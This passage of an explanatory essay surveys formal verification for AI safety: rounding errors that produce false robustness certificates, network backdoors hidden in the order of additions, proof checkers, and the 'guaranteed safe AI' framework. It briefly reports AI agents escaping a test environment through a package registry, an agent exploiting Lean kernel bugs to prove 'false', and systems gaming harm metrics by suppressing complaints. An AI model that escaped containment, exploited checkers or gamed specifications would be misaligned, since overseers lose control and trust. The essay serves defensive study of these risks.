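For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search at the standard distances for these models, which are between 0.141 and 0.3, found no false certificate for any test image.

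Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights so that it adds a million to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracts the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants stay the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.06 apart near a million, compared with about 0.0000001 near 1, so adding a million erases small differences between values.

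The manipulated network still labelled 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at the standard distance, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to the other two models produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of each model's certificates.

Murray's solution is to calculate a bound $D$ on how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere in the region. In outline, the certifier then requires

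$$m > L\,\varepsilon + D.$$

In the example above, a $D$ of 0.6 would make the check fail. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and still takes only milliseconds per image. It rejected few valid certificates on most models, but more on CIFAR-10. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. The certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program that has no such proof.

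Szász and colleagues used the order of additions to hide a *backdoor*, which makes a network misbehave under conditions the attacker chooses. One neuron calculates a sum like the one at the start of this discussion, and the result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong labels. On a GPU with the PyTorch library, one such network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed one at a time.

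In a test of eight verifiers in ten configurations, all ten missed two backdoors. One depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The other activates only when additions happen in a rare order, which none of the eight environments tested used.

Interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of additions and the same rounding as the deployed software. If the order can vary between runs, the verifier has to allow for the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard to find. Jia and Rinard instead suggest restricting all weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, large enough that the computer can round every result back to its exact value.

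In greedy decoding, rounding can change which token the model picks when the two highest token scores are almost equal. A proof that the model never picks a particular token must therefore show that the token's score is always below the highest score by a margin larger than the possible rounding error.

### Counterexamples near the boundary

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Suppose a network computes $x + 0.9$, and the claim is that its output never exceeds 1 for inputs up to 0.1. The claim is true, but earlier verification contests accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a small tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the input 0.10005, which gives an output of 1.00005. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one verifier could then prove a claim while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct.

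In 2026, the contest stopped allowing tolerance on inputs. The organisers ran the network on each submitted input with a fixed version of the software. A counterexample was fully valid only if the resulting output violated the claim with no tolerance either. If the output was within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still received full points, since its calculation might have differed slightly. But the organisers couldn't use such a result to penalise another tool for reporting a proof.

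The organisers' software also rounds its results, so its verdict on a borderline case may differ from the exact answer. The new rule at least makes these verdicts reproducible.

### Proofs that a small program can check

The first condition concerns mistakes in the verifier's own code. Most of the tools in the 2026 contest gave at least one incorrect result. Verifiers are complex programs optimised for speed, so proving a whole one correct is usually impractical. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an alternative in which the verifier writes out a proof of each result and a much simpler program checks it, so users have to trust only the checker.

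The two-ReLU network from the section on trained networks shows how this works. It computes the distance $y$ between two inputs that lie between 0 and 1, and the claim is that $y$ never exceeds 1. The verifier splits the problem into two cases according to the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the network computes $y = x_1 - x_2$, and the proof tells the checker to add two known inequalities:

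$$x_1 \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad -x_2 \le 0 \quad\text{together give}\quad x_1 - x_2 \le 1.$$

This contradicts $y > 1$, so there is no violation in this case. The other case is the same with the inputs swapped. The checker confirms that the two cases cover every input and that the additions are correct. Its check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the inequalities.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) introduces proofs of this kind for a verifier called Marabou. If a rounding error leads the verifier to a false conclusion, the check fails and the user gets a warning. But Marabou's own checker also uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents a checker with exact arithmetic and a formally proved core. It is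 more reliable but slower.

The proofs can be extremely large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents methods for removing unnecessary parts. The best one reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and checking time by 30% to 88%.

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong et al., 2025) introduces a more compact proof format that works with several verifiers. The proof lists only the combinations of ReLU signs that the verifier considered. For each combination, the checker uses a linear programming solver to confirm that no violation is possible. The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with about 20,000 for a leading verifier.

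The verifier NeuralSAT and the new checker found and checked proofs for 363 of 400 true claims about image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. Marabou and its checker did so for 70. Some of the difference arises because NeuralSAT is the faster verifier. The new checker requires more trust than its length suggests, because it relies on Gurobi, a commercial solver that works with floating-point numbers.

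A valid proof may apply to a different network from the deployed one if converting the network to the verifier's format changes it. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a system, built in the proof assistant Lean, that runs and verifies a network from the same description, so it doesn't need a separate conversion.

Proof assistants have bugs too. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers recently fixed several in its kernel, the core program that checks every proof. An OpenAI model helped find the first, and AI-driven testing found three more. An OpenAI agent exploited one of these in two ways to make Lean accept a proof of "false". Any statement follows from "false", including "this program is safe". Users can reduce this risk by running important proofs through a second, independent checker. Developers can keep the kernel small enough for people to inspect, or prove it correct in another system.

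The second condition, that the axioms are consistent, is a smaller worry in practice. If a proved safety claim were false, some run of the program would lead to a violation after finitely many steps. The axioms could also prove that this run exists, which would contradict the safety claim. Consistent axioms therefore can't prove a false safety claim. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so consistency always remains an assumption. But every proof in the system depends on that assumption, and logicians have studied it for a century.

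### Specifications and models that miss the danger

The third condition fails when a valid proof covers the wrong property. For example, the proof may rely on a list of forbidden email addresses that omits versions with "at" spelled out.

Mathematicians have the same problem. OpenAI's October 2026 collection of proofs includes a formal theorem about the Riemann zeta function. Lean can check the proof, but people have to read the definitions to make sure the formal statement means what they think it means. Kang and Kim note that the collection listed its review status as unchecked.

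A small mistake in a specification can become serious when a system is good at finding ways to satisfy the specification. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a measurable substitute for harm may agree with human judgement in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for it. For example, if a specification measures harm by the number of complaints, a system can satisfy it by making complaints difficult to submit.

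The escape of OpenAI's agents from their test environment in July 2026 illustrates the fourth condition. According to Kang and Kim, the tests treated the package registry as a channel for downloading software, but agents could also make the real registry send requests of its own. A safety proof based on the same model of the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

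Nobody can prove by mathematics alone that a model matches a real system. Someone has to compare the two, and an attacker will look for anything the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues nevertheless argue that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose a framework with three components:

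- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

The world model is necessary because harm depends on what happens after the network produces an output. For a machine that makes DNA to order, the world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification would forbid sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from accepted sequences stays below a set limit.

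Their main argument is that testing isn't enough. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also mention backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. They cite bridges as a precedent for the benefits of theory. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

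Everyone agrees on what a bridge collapse is, so bridge engineers have a clearer task than AI developers, who would often have to define the failure first.

Guarantees can vary in strength, so Dalrymple and colleagues rate each component on its own scale. The table shows some of the levels.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, 0 to 5 | 0: none; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked | 4: models formally derived from the laws of physics; 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
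| Specification, 0 to 7 | 1: a panel of human judges; 2: ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 3: handwritten rules for limited properties; 5: AI-written parts that people have checked | 6: handwritten rules for comprehensive safety; 7: everything people might want in any context |
| Verifier, 0 to 10 | 1: informal tests; 4: automated attacks on the system | 6: tests that would eventually cover every input; 8: tests with a known bound on what remains uncovered | 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

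They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. A high level for one component doesn't make up for a low level in another. BEAVER's bounds on toxic responses are sound, which corresponds to level 9 for the verifier, but its specification is a trained classifier, which is closest to level 2. The proofs about single ACAS Xu decisions combine a level 9 verifier with a level 3 specification, but they don't model how the two aircraft move afterwards.

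Under the framework, a verifier could check each output before the system acts on it, even if nobody understands the network or has proved anything about its weights. The network could still produce unsafe outputs, but the verifier would block them.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a 2023 proposal by two of them, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, that relies less on neural networks. AI would write ordinary programs with proofs, or extract the algorithm a network has learned and turn it into a verifiable program. The deployed system would run that program instead of the network. People wouldn't need to understand the program or the proof, because a checker with a few hundred lines of code could confirm the result.

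Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend these proofs to hardware. Sensors, memory and processors would come with proofs based on physics, and a protocol would reveal any failure or tampering. They suggest early applications such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot produce certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time.

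These examples don't require a general definition of harm. A list of forbidden DNA sequences, for instance, is exact, but it doesn't protect against dangerous sequences missing from it. The hardware guarantees also require an accurate model of every physical attack that might matter.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a proof can take uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a guarantee proved for $n$ steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least

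$$(1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

With an error rate of one in a million per step, a guarantee for 1,000 steps holds with a probability of about 99.9%, but at one in a thousand the probability falls to about 37%. Guarantees over long periods therefore need extremely accurate models, and someone has to justify the estimate of $\epsilon$.

They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. But a safety proof has to cover everything the system might cause, while an AI needs only one plan that works and can adapt it as events unfold. People may also be unable to interpret the AI's own model of the world.

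Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest allowing for a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. This keeps the proof sound but can make the guarantee impossible to prove. For example, if the model includes every possible use of a chemistry lesson, some of those uses will be harmful, so the lesson will fail a specification that forbids all harm.

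Their most general reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes these explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough for a proof to be useful.

Another objection is that proofs merely move the problem from whether a system is safe to whether the specification and the model are right. Kang and Kim largely accept this but still consider the change valuable. Many proofs can share the same checker, axioms and definitions, so people can examine these carefully once and reuse them. Developers still have to compare the model with each new system, but they know where to look for the remaining risks.

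Whether this makes the problem easier depends on the property. "Nobody can log in without the right password" is much easier to review than the thousands of lines of code that enforce it. For "the chatbot never gives harmful advice", writing the specification may be as hard as the original problem. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to identify the network's beliefs.

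They respond that most other approaches also need a formal definition of what the AI should do. AI could help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two of them conflict. Developers can also specify safety for a whole system when they can't specify it for the parts. For example, nobody can define exactly what counts as a picture of a pedestrian, but "the car doesn't hit anyone" is much easier to define. This works well for cars because the harm is a physical event, whereas the harm from a chatbot's text usually depends on how people understand and use it.

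### Proofs written by AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialist work. They expected AI to automate much of it, and this is now happening in mathematics. For example, according to Kang and Kim, OpenAI's October 2026 collection contained 722 manuscripts at its release, written by an unreleased model that had been given about 4,000 problems.

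OpenAI warns that some results without a computer-checkable proof could have issues, but many of the manuscripts come with proofs that Lean can check. If the checker is sound, it rejects every invalid proof, no matter how unreliable the AI is.

Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop both the theory of rounding errors in neural networks and its Rocq proofs. Murray's audit focused on the definitions, axioms and statements of the main theorems, while Rocq checked the proof steps.

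The cost of expert labour is therefore a much weaker objection to safety proofs than it was in 2024. But AI still can't prove a false property, and some safe networks may have no proof short enough to write down.

Easier proof-writing is most useful when a good specification already exists. When an AI translates a program from C to Rust, for example, a proof can show that both versions behave the same way. The original program is the specification, so the translation will also reproduce its mistakes. Mathematical theorems also have exact statements. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ if $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Researchers have no similarly exact statement of "this model never gives harmful advice", and easier proof-writing doesn't provide one.

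AI can draft formal specifications, but someone still has to check them. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train AI to translate mathematics into formal language. The method accepts a translated statement as correct if the AI can prove it and if, like the original, it helps to prove other statements. Provability would be a poor test for a safety specification, because mistakes can make a specification easier to satisfy.

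Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a car never crashes at speeds between 20 and 30 metres per second, but accidentally writes the condition as a speed of at least 30 and at most 20. No speed meets both requirements, so there are no cases to check, and the checker correctly accepts a one-line proof that the car never crashes.
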